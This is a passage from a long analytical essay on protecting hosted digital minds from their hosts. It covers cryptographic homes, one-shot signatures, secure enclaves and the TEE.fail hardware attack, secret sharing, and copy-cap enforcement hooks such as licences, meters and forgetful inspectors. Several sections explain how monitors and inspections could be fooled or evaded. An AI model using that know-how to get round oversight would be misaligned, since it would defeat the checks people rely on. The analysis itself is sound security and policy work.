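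3. The host gets one secret from each device on the current list. If the seventh bit is 0, it asks the seventh device for the signature on 0, and if the bit is 1, for the signature on 1.
4. The controller checks all 100 signatures and moves her forward.

If the host later restores her and tries a different input, the hash function's output will probably differ in about half its bits. For each changed bit, the host needs a secret that its device will no longer give out.

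A hundred devices may be too few. A host can avoid the problem by finding two inputs that produce the same string. Because it can vary both inputs freely, it needs only about 2⁵⁰ attempts, or roughly a quadrillion, which modern computers can manage. Using 256 devices would raise the number to about 2¹²⁸, which is far beyond their capacity.

The scheme also uses up many devices. If the bookkeeper received a batch of messages every subjective minute, she would need 144,000 devices every subjective day. The scheme would be more practical for somebody who read her letters once a day and needed only 100. Both would have to trust the manufacturer, because a dishonest one could make two devices with the same serial number.

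#### Quantum keys

Copying an unknown quantum state is physically impossible, so Christiano also sketched a version in which a small quantum computer replaces the trusted hardware. Before each step, the controller would have the quantum computer irreversibly change a quantum secret and prove that it had done so. He put the chance that this could work at 85 percent or more, but said that it needed new ideas. Cryptographers have since developed a related tool, a quantum key that can sign only one message. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (2025) presents the first provably secure construction. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), reading out the signature destroys the key's quantum state, whereas an ordinary key would need a public ledger or a trusted bulletin board to enforce a single use. A host could sign each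 input with a one-shot key, naming the next key in the same message, and could not then sign a second input for the same step.

None of this protects copies made before the quantum secret was set up. Christiano's version would also fail against a host with a quantum computer large enough to run the entire home, and he expects such computers to exist eventually.

### The host can still stop her

The strongest objection in the comments under Christiano's post was that a host can still pause or delete a person in a secure home. If the host won't accept her conditions, all she can do is refuse to run, which is close to what the host was threatening. The host can also isolate her by cutting off her messages. She could at least pause herself until someone she trusted got in touch, sparing herself the months of solitude that a host with fast hardware could otherwise inflict in an afternoon.

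Protection against rewinding also makes her backups hard to use. If the host deletes her and a friend has a copy of her encrypted state from last month, the controller can't distinguish the friend's rescue from an attacker's attempt to rewind her. To restore her, the friend would need every input she has received since the backup, in order and with the original signatures, and would have to rerun her through the whole month. A hostile host is unlikely to hand over those records. She could appoint several trusted people to jointly certify that she was lost and allow a restart, but she would still lose everything since the backup, and the same people could conspire to rewind her.

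The reply was that a host that can get nothing out of a person has no reason to capture her. A criminal who collects minds to run as slaves wouldn't bother with one that he couldn't read, edit, rewind or torture. This argument works well against the slave trader in "Lena" and Hanson's pirates. The protection also strengthens the policy of refusing to give in to threats, because the host can only threaten to stop running her and can no longer edit away her resolve or wear it down with a million attempts.

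But a host may want something other than her labour. It could demand a ransom from her friends, or delete her because a rival paid it to. Even a host with no wish to enslave her would switch her off if her bill went unpaid. A host could also store her encrypted state and wait. Christiano accepts that someone may break the cryptography, either because it rests on a mistaken assumption or because enormous computers become available, and a host that had kept her state for fifty years could then read it.

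One commenter suggested that an outside agency could regularly check that hosts were running everyone in their care and held an up-to-date state of each person. Encryption would make the first check easier, because the agency could send the bookkeeper a random number each morning and ask her to return it with her signature, which the host couldn't forge. The agency would not need to look inside her home, whereas an inspector counting copies might insist on it.

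### Chips that hide data from their operators

Because computing on encrypted data is so slow, people who want to hide data from a cloud company today usually use a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering a program. The processor decrypts the data inside this protected area and works on it much as usual. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. The bookkeeper would have to trust a chipmaker such as Intel, but in theory not her host.

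The bookkeeper would use remote attestation to check that a distant machine has this protection. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes how the protected area proves that the program it is running has the expected fingerprint, using a signature that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. She could read the program's published code beforehand, work out its fingerprint, and send her state only if it matched the fingerprint in the proof. If the code showed that the program erased her state whenever she moved out, she would have the proof of erasure that an ordinary computer can't give. She would still need a counter, because the host could switch the machine off and restart the program from an older saved state.

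Nous Research, an AI company, and engineers from the cryptocurrency projects Flashbots and Teleport tried out such protection in 2024 with an AI agent called TEE_HEE. They wanted to prove that no human was secretly writing the agent's posts on X. They gave a program in a protected area the passwords to an email account and an X account. The program replaced both passwords with new ones it generated, and removed any phone number, connected app or open session that the makers could have used to get back in. It also generated the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. After these steps, it produced an attestation containing the account's name, so anyone who checked the attestation and the published code could see that the makers no longer had access. The agent posted every half hour. After seven days, the program released the passwords so the makers could recover the accounts.

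TEE_HEE shows that a program can keep passwords from the people who set it up, but it is a limited example of how to protect a mind. The language model that wrote the posts ran on an outside service, which the makers had to trust to answer honestly. In the same arrangement, the bookkeeper's bank card would be secure, but her thinking would run on somebody else's computer. The makers also pointed out that they could still shut down the machine. Releasing the passwords was a sensible precaution, since Hu and colleagues warn that sealing up an unreliable AI agent can make its mistakes more harmful when nobody has a way to stop it.

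### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at about $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. With those keys, they could produce valid attestations for programs that had no protection. They also extracted secret keys from a protected program on AMD's newest server processors.

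Nvidia's protection for AI chips relies on the processor beside them, so the attack undermined it too. The researchers ran AI workloads without protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation. They also broke the guarantees of every application built on dstack, the software framework that TEE_HEE had used.

A forged attestation could be worse for the bookkeeper than none, because she would voluntarily send her state to an unfamiliar host that she might otherwise have avoided. The host would then have an unprotected copy and all five powers. It could also use the same stolen key to deceive any number of people, so the attack would take very few resources per victim.

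Intel and AMD do not regard this as a failure of their products. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that it doesn't aim to protect against physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no fix. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that both companies responded similarly to two other recent attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says no software update can fix the weakness in existing processors.

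Chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider's guards and worries about hackers. But Bruce Schneier objects on his blog, Schneier on Security, that physical access is exactly the threat these systems are supposed to protect against. He is right about digital persons, because their hosts control physical access to the hardware.

Some services have responded to TEE.fail by checking where a machine is, or by accepting only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. This would help the bookkeeper if the company that owned the building had more to lose than to gain by abusing her. It would also reduce the number of people who could abuse her, from everyone with an administrator password to the few who could tamper with a server unnoticed. But she would again depend on the character of the company that ran the building.

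The essay *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues that nobody can make a physical object perfectly secure, but that designers can make breaking into it prohibitively expensive. A chip that is too expensive to break into for one digital bookkeeper's labour may still be worth attacking for a thief who expects to copy her a million times.

### Dividing a stored mind among several hosts

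Ordinary encryption protects the bookkeeper while she is in storage, and it takes very little computation. Someone who steals an encrypted snapshot of her can't read it without the key. But she can't guard the key while she isn't running, and anyone who has both the key and the snapshot can run her.

She can reduce this risk by splitting the key among several hosts with a method called secret sharing. To let any two hosts rebuild a secret number, she draws a straight line whose height at zero is the secret and gives each host a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. Curves with more bends let her require three or more hosts. She could split her whole state the same way, but each share would be as large as the state, so it is more efficient to split only the key and let every host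 keep a full encrypted copy of her state.

Suppose there are n hosts and any t of them can rebuild the key. Then t hosts must collude to read her. To destroy her, enough hosts must erase their shares to leave fewer than t, which takes n − t + 1 of them. The two numbers always have the same sum:

t + (n − t + 1) = n + 1

When a digital person is split among five hosts, the number of hosts needed to read her and the number needed to destroy her add up to six, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. If any two hosts can rebuild her, two can collude to read her, but destroying her takes four. If rebuilding her takes four hosts, four must collude to read her, but two can destroy her.

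The table adds probabilities for five hosts, assuming that each independently has a 10 percent chance of being dishonest and that dishonest hosts would join any plot.

| Hosts needed to read her | Hosts needed to destroy her | Chance that enough are dishonest to read her | Chance that enough are dishonest to destroy her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
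| 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

The top row describes leaving a complete, readable snapshot with each of five hosts. Rows near the top suit someone who mainly fears death, and lower rows suit someone with dangerous secrets. With a single host, each risk would be 10 percent, more than ten times as high as in the middle row. With nine hosts, any five of which can rebuild her, each risk falls to about 0.09 percent.

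These figures depend heavily on the hosts being independent. Five companies in one country may all obey the same court order, and one of them may buy the other four. Hosts can also lose their shares through bankruptcy or carelessness, which is a reason to set t somewhat lower than if dishonesty were the only risk.

Splitting the key can also make rewinding harder. Each time she saves a new state, she can encrypt it with a new key and ask the hosts to erase their shares of the old key. Restoring last month's state would then require t hosts that had secretly kept their old shares.

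But secret sharing protects her only in storage. To run her, someone has to combine the shares, and an ordinary machine that combines them can read all of her. She would need the hosts to release their shares only to an obfuscated controller or a chip that they trusted, and she would then face the overhead and weaknesses of those defences again.

### The five powers under each defence

The table shows what a host could still do to the bookkeeper under each defence, assuming the defence works as designed. "Copy" means making a copy the host can run, since anyone can duplicate encrypted data. For comparison, the first row shows a person who has her own machine and its keys but buys electricity from a utility.

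| Defence | Pause | Read | Copy | Edit | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own machine | Only the utility can | No | No | No | Only the utility can, if she has no saved state |
| Homomorphic encryption alone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but without seeing the effect | Yes |
| Christiano's home | Yes | No | Yes, and can rewind her | No | Yes |
| Christiano's home with a counter or disposable devices | Yes | No | Exact repeats only | No | Yes |
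| Trusted execution environment, if the host doesn't tamper with the hardware | Yes | No | Can rewind her unless there is a counter | No | Yes |
| Trusted execution environment, if the host does tamper with the hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stored state with its key split among five hosts, three of which can rebuild it | Three together, by withholding their shares | Three together | Three together | Three together | Three together |

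## How enforcement of copy limits adds to the power over hosted minds

A copy cap is a legal limit on how many instances of a digital person may run. Some of the writers most concerned about digital persons want caps, partly for those persons' sake. But to enforce a cap, a public authority has to find out which minds are running on other people's machines and stop the ones without permission. The authority would therefore gain some of a host's five powers and hold them over everyone, including people who have never made a copy.

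### Why limit copying?

Anyone able to mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause could win an election by making voters. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would have to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. Welfare payments raise a similar problem. If a state paid every resident $1,000 a month and a digital person cost $10 a month to run, anyone could make a copy, collect its payment and keep $990. Copying would continue until the payment had fallen to near $10, which would not feed a human. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that distributing the money according to how much each recipient would benefit would not help the humans, because a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital person alive for a year.

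Bostrom and Shulman also want limits for the copies' own sake, to prevent the underclass of compliant workers described earlier.

These limits need not apply only to digital persons. Shulman and Bostrom say that human societies would probably also restrict reproduction if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by shovelling garden waste into a reactor. They suggest that the state could ration permits to reproduce, or require parents to post a bond large enough to support their offspring. People who copied themselves might have to share their one vote with the copies.

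Making copies share one vote requires officials to know much less about private machines than rationing copies does. A hidden copy gains its maker no influence until it tries to vote, when officials can ask who it is. The same applies to a welfare payment that copies must divide. A cheat could still make minds that aren't copies of anyone, so some check on new minds would remain necessary. But copies that someone is exploiting in secret will never vote or claim benefits, so the authorities would have to look for them.

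### What an authority would need to know and do

*The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) discusses how hard that search could be. Hanson imagines that an upload costs $1 a year to run but that regulation has raised the legal wage to $100. John Smith, an upload, wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hiring them legally would cost $1,000,000 a year, while running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. Because the copies presumably wouldn't report him, the authorities would again have to inspect any computer that could hold them.

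Enforcing a cap on copies would require identifying each mind, counting its instances, checking whether each has permission, and stopping those that don't. Each task needs an enforcement hook, meaning a function that the law requires in hardware or hosting software. The table covers the case where a public registry runs the scheme. "Key" means the cryptographic key that makes the hook work.

| Hook | Power it creates | Who holds the key | What happens if it fails |
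|---|---|---|---|
| Identity tag: a signed label that ties a state to a registered person | Limited reading, since the holder can trace her from host to host | The registry | She looks like an illegal copy, or a forger's copy passes as her |
| Instance meter: a counter that reports which minds a machine is running | Reading of when, where and how fast she runs | The registry and the meter's manufacturer | She appears to exceed her cap, or hidden copies go uncounted |
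| Inspection port: a channel through which an inspector can examine a state | Reading and copying, and also editing if the port can write | The inspectors, and perhaps the engineers who maintain it | An intruder takes whole minds, or inspectors are locked out |
| Licence to run: a signed, expiring permission that the machine needs to run a mind | Pausing, and ending if nobody keeps her state | The registry | She stops when the licence expires |
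| Remote halt: a signed command that stops a particular mind | Pausing and ending on demand | The registry, or a court | A false command stops her, or a lost one leaves an illegal copy running |

An identity tag is data, so anyone who copies the emulated bookkeeper also copies her tag. The registry could tell two instances apart only if each had something that nobody could duplicate, such as a key inside a tamper-resistant chip. A thief could also remove the tag. An inspector who found an untagged mind would have to read it to compare it with the records of registered persons.

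The meter has to recognise minds as well as measure computing power, because the same hardware can run one fast person or many slow ones. The law would also have to say whether a spur that lasts an hour counts toward the cap. If it doesn't, an employer can replace its spurs every hour without limit. If it does, the meter must report every start and stop, which gives the registry a detailed record of each person's working life.

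The inspection port creates the most power, because reading a mind's whole state copies it. A reader of *Secure homes for digital people* suggested loading a mind onto a chip and then blowing a fuse so that nothing outside could write to the chip's memory. This would prevent editing, but as another reader pointed out, anyone who could still read the memory could run the mind on other hardware without the fuse.

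A smuggler can block a remote halt by unplugging the network cable, but he can't get around a licence that way, because the machine stops when the licence runs out. An authority that took smuggling seriously would therefore prefer licences. But if the registry's computers broke down, licences would eventually stop everybody, which remote halts would not do.

### An authority with a host's powers

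Suppose the bookkeeper has bought her own machine and keeps it in a vault with its passwords. At first, only the electricity company can pause her. Once the law requires her to have a licence to run, the registry can too. If the law also requires a port for inspectors, they can read her. Changing hosts doesn't help, because every legal host must obey the same registry. On the republican view discussed earlier, the registry dominates her unless something outside it, such as the courts, controls how it uses these powers.

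The registry may also enforce more than copy limits. Bostrom and Shulman expect that other laws, including minimum wages, safety rules and bans on gambling or drugs, might have to be enforced inside computers once most people live there. There may be good reasons for each of these laws, but each also gives officials another reason to look inside. Officials could stop the bookkeeper for something she had published with the same command they would use if she were an illegal copy.

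### Tools and excuses for the host

Hosts would install and maintain the inspection hooks. The administrator of a data centre can already save a mind's raw state, but may be unable to interpret it. The hooks would be of little use without software that could, so the authorities would have to develop that software and test it on many minds. A host that obtained it could interpret the bookkeeper's unspoken thoughts, which had been private because the host couldn't make sense of the saved state.

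The enforcement hooks also give a host a plausible excuse for pausing a person or reading her state when it has no other explanation. It can tell the bookkeeper that a gap in her day was a check ordered by the registry, or tell an auditor that a 3 a.m. read of her state was a compliance test.

A host could use a copy limit to get rid of a person it no longer wants to run. Suppose she may run only one instance. The host starts another from last night's snapshot and lets the meter report it. Both instances have a genuine tag, and both sincerely say that they are the original. If the registry stops both while it investigates, the host has shut her down without breaking its contract. If the registry instead punishes whoever started the extra instance and leaves both running, a host could use the same trick to get around the limit. The registry would have to move both instances to another host,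 so that the first host gained nothing.

### Defences that a cap would outlaw

Christiano's encrypted home would hide the bookkeeper's state from an inspector as well as from her host. The inspector would see random-looking data and couldn't tell whether it held one contented bookkeeper or a hundred prisoners. Hanson warned in 1994 that covert copying might continue even under a world government, perhaps with the help of cryptography. A government determined to enforce a cap would therefore be tempted to ban encrypted minds or demand a spare key to each of them. Anyone with the bookkeeper's spare key and a copy of her encrypted state could read and run her. The government would also have to ban machines without hooks, which are the machines that a self-hosting person would most want to own.

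Encrypting a mind is partly compatible with counting its copies. The tamper-resistant counter that stops a host from rewinding the bookkeeper also stops it from running a second instance of her on different inputs. She could prove to the registry that her home contains only one instance of her, without revealing her thoughts, by showing that it accepts only inputs signed by one particular chip. That might be enough for elections and welfare payments. It would not show that she was alone, because a home with terabytes of memory has room for captives, and it would not detect an unprotected copy of her on another machine.

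### One key for everybody

Suppose that a billion digital persons live with a thousand hosts of equal size, and that each host has a 1 percent chance each year of a break-in or a corrupt manager that exposes everyone inside. On average, ten hosts fail each year and ten million people are harmed. If a registry that can stop anyone also has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that harms all billion, it adds another ten million expected victims a year, doubling the total.

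The average doesn't show how many people are harmed at once or whether they can recover. When a host fails, its residents may be able to move, or friends can restore them elsewhere from a backup. When the registry's key is stolen, the thief can threaten all billion digital persons at once. Keeping backups with five different hosts doesn't protect a person from this, because all five need the same registry's permission to run her. An invading army or a new government could also take over a single registry far more easily than a thousand separate companies.

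A registry might be much safer than an ordinary host, since a government could spend heavily on protecting one key. At a 0.01 percent chance of failure each year, the registry would add only 1 percent to the average harm. But its key would be worth more to attackers than anything a single host has, and the officials who use it every day would be a risk however securely it was stored.

### A licence that lapses

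Suppose the bookkeeper runs at a thousand times human speed and needs a new licence every 24 hours. She experiences each day as about 2.7 years, so she renews no more often than many professionals renew their permits. If a clerk mistakenly marks her as a duplicate, the registry doesn't send the new licence, and her machine stops when the old one expires.

A registry might mistakenly withhold a hosted person's licence, so that her host has to stop running her. The host receives no rent while she is stopped, and its contract lets it clear the memory of any tenant who hasn't paid for seven days. A friend appeals for her, since she can't do so herself. The registry takes 30 days to admit its mistake and issue the licence, but the host erased her 23 days earlier. The registry can say that it only withheld a signature, and the host can say that it obeyed the law and enforced an ordinary contract.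 If no one else has a recent snapshot, the registry and the host have together killed her, though neither ordered her death.

A rule that hosts must store the states of stopped persons would prevent this at little cost, but she would still lose a great deal. In 30 days, colleagues running at a thousand times human speed would live through 30,000 days, or about 82 years. She would wake with the same memories and half-finished accounts, but her profession would have changed beyond recognition and her friends would have had decades to forget her.

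Letting her run during the appeal also has a drawback, because an employer could keep illegal copies running by appealing. The table shows the consequences of each arrangement.

| During the appeal | If she was legal all along | If she was an illegal copy |
|---|---|---|
| She is paused for 30 days | Her colleagues live 82 years without her | Her employer gains nothing |
| She runs at full speed for 30 days | She loses nothing | Her employer gets up to 82 years of work |
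| She runs at human speed for 30 days | She loses touch with her colleagues but can talk to humans | Her employer gets a month of work |
| She runs at full speed and judges at the same speed spend 30 of their days on the case | She has a month of worry | Her employer gets a month of work |

The last arrangement is by far the best, and it would take 43 minutes of clock time. It requires digital judges, or at least fast ones, and a registry that will accept their rulings within the hour.

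Licence length matters in a similar way. If the registry withdraws permission from an illegal copy, the copy can keep running until its current licence expires. At a thousand times human speed, that is up to 2.7 subjective years with a daily licence and 19 with a weekly one. But longer licences give the registry more time to correct its mistakes before anyone stops. With a billion renewals a day, an error rate of one in a million would wrongly stop a thousand people every day.

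### The case for looking inside

Bostrom and Shulman want society to monitor private computers because digital minds could otherwise be "helplessly and invisibly created, imprisoned" or murdered inside one.

The argument for monitoring is strong. If nobody may look inside the machine, a host that rewinds the bookkeeper's memory each time it mistreats her faces no check, because she can't complain about what she doesn't remember. Leaving private computers unmonitored would protect her from the registry's power but not from the host's.

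Inspection would also make ordinary law work better. In the earlier example of a $10,000 illegal copy, the fine had to be enormous because the authorities found so few copies. If they found half, a fine of $20,000 would be enough.

Licences would protect people as well as restrict them. A stolen snapshot is valuable because a thief can run it on any suitable computer. If every such computer required a licence, and the registry issued one only when the person on record asked for it, the thief would have to build his own hardware or defeat the lock. This would be the best available protection against the mass theft that Hanson feared. The bookkeeper might reasonably accept the risk of the registry wrongly stopping her if it also made it harder for strangers to run her.

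#### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind could search a private machine without exposing the private lives inside. It would have full access, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that everyone affected could check how it worked. Hanson similarly describes short-lived police copies that study private information and report only violations of the law. He also imagines a "safe" in which copies can examine secrets but can send out only a single bit, a yes or a no.

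This would improve on human inspectors, who remember what they see and can later be bribed to reveal it. But the proposal depends on where the inspector runs. If it runs on the host's machine, the host controls everything that reaches it and could show it a faked scene of contented bookkeepers. If it runs on the authority's machine, the host has to send the bookkeeper's state there, which gives another party a copy of her. For inspections between rival countries, Shulman suggests that teams from both sides work inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Both sides would still need to trust the hardware that runs it.

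A series of one-bit reports can also reveal a lot, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one person among a million. If officials could choose a new question for each visit, they could learn almost anything about the bookkeeper, even if every inspector forgot her. The public would therefore have to set the questions in advance, as well as the code. Reading the code might not be enough either. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a less skilled party may fail to spot a hidden function in minds built to enforce treaties.

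Forgetting also makes appeals harder, because an inspector that reported a crime and then lost its memory can't explain what it saw. A court could rerun a deterministic inspector on the same data and check that it gave the same answer, but only if someone had kept the bookkeeper's state from the moment of the inspection. If the inspector is itself a person, erasing its memory after each visit would be the rewinding that other digital persons fear, and the inspector would need to have freely agreed to this.

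### A check on hosts or a further master

Hanson's main objection is that the surveillance would be hard to manage. In his debate with Hughes, he says that the further a rule moves people from what they would otherwise do, the more they gain by evading it and the more "Draconian" the enforcement must be. He found it hard to imagine regulators keeping wages above about ten times the unregulated level. Regulators would also need power over the whole world, because one country without the rule could take all the business.

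James Hughes, a bioethicist, agreed about the need for global government but thought that enforcement might become cheap. He gave speeding as an example, admitting that he broke the limit every day and had received two tickets in ten years. Using police officers to catch every speeder would be unaffordable, but trackers in cars could do it cheaply. The public would then have to decide whether it wanted the limit, and he expected that people might raise it. He also conceded that democracies sometimes destroy liberties and waste vast sums in the name of security.

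Hughes may well be right about how much computing enforcement would take. If every mind had a full-time inspector running at the same speed, the inspectors would need about as much computing as the people they watched, and a check lasting 1 percent of the time would need about 1 percent as much. But if surveillance takes little computing, the objection about power becomes more serious. Shulman imagines an authority with one trustworthy monitor for every resident. Unlike guards in a human dictatorship, who can change their minds, these monitors would be regularly replaced from the same saved state so that their loyalties never drift. He notes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian government permanent.

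Some ways of enforcing copy limits protect hosted people better than others. An inspection can expose a cruel host without giving anyone the power to halt a hosted person. If the inspector finds an illegal copy, a court can punish the host and move the copy to safety. A licence or remote halt acts on the hosted person directly, so it harms the exploited copy that the cap was partly meant to protect. People mainly concerned about captive minds therefore have good reason to support inspections and be wary of halts. Preventing a rapid increase in voters or workers may require halts too, though sharing votes and payments among copies might solve much of that problem.

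Dividing the registry's power would reduce the danger, but it involves the same kind of trade-off as splitting a stored mind's key among several hosts. If any one of five independent registries could renew the bookkeeper's licence, all five would have to refuse before she stopped, but an illegal copier would need only one corrupt registry. Requiring three of the five to renew would guard against both failures, though no arrangement removes both risks. A society using such a system therefore has to decide whether it would rather stop some innocent people or let some illegal copies run. Letting some copies run seems better, because people who are stopped may not survive.

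### Controls on AI chips in December 2026

Digital persons don't exist, so no government enforces a cap on copies of them. But governments do want to control advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them out of rival countries, and some of the proposed controls resemble the hooks above. In 2024, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that chips could need a periodically renewed licence to operate. Withholding the renewal would shut the chip off. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, raised the worry about a single key in 2025, when it publicly opposed kill switches and argued that they would help hackers and hostile governments.

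Location checks are closer to becoming law in the United States. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes them as a key proposal for enforcing export controls against large-scale smuggling. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include inspecting facilities, relying on companies' own statements, and making each chip reply to a signal so that its location can be checked. The industry's trade association called the mandates "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips.

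*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which would have the government require a security mechanism on exported chips within a year of enactment. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would let a smuggler move the evidence before inspectors arrived. The objection would be even stronger for digital persons, because a host warned of a visit could send its illegal copies elsewhere in seconds.

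The bill had not become law by December 3, when Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Even if Congress passes it, the mechanism it describes would locate chips to detect smuggling, but would not disable them or show what is running on them. A registry of minds would also need meters, ports and licences, which would be much harder to build. But a chip that already had its own identity and regularly answered an authority's signals would make some of that work easier.
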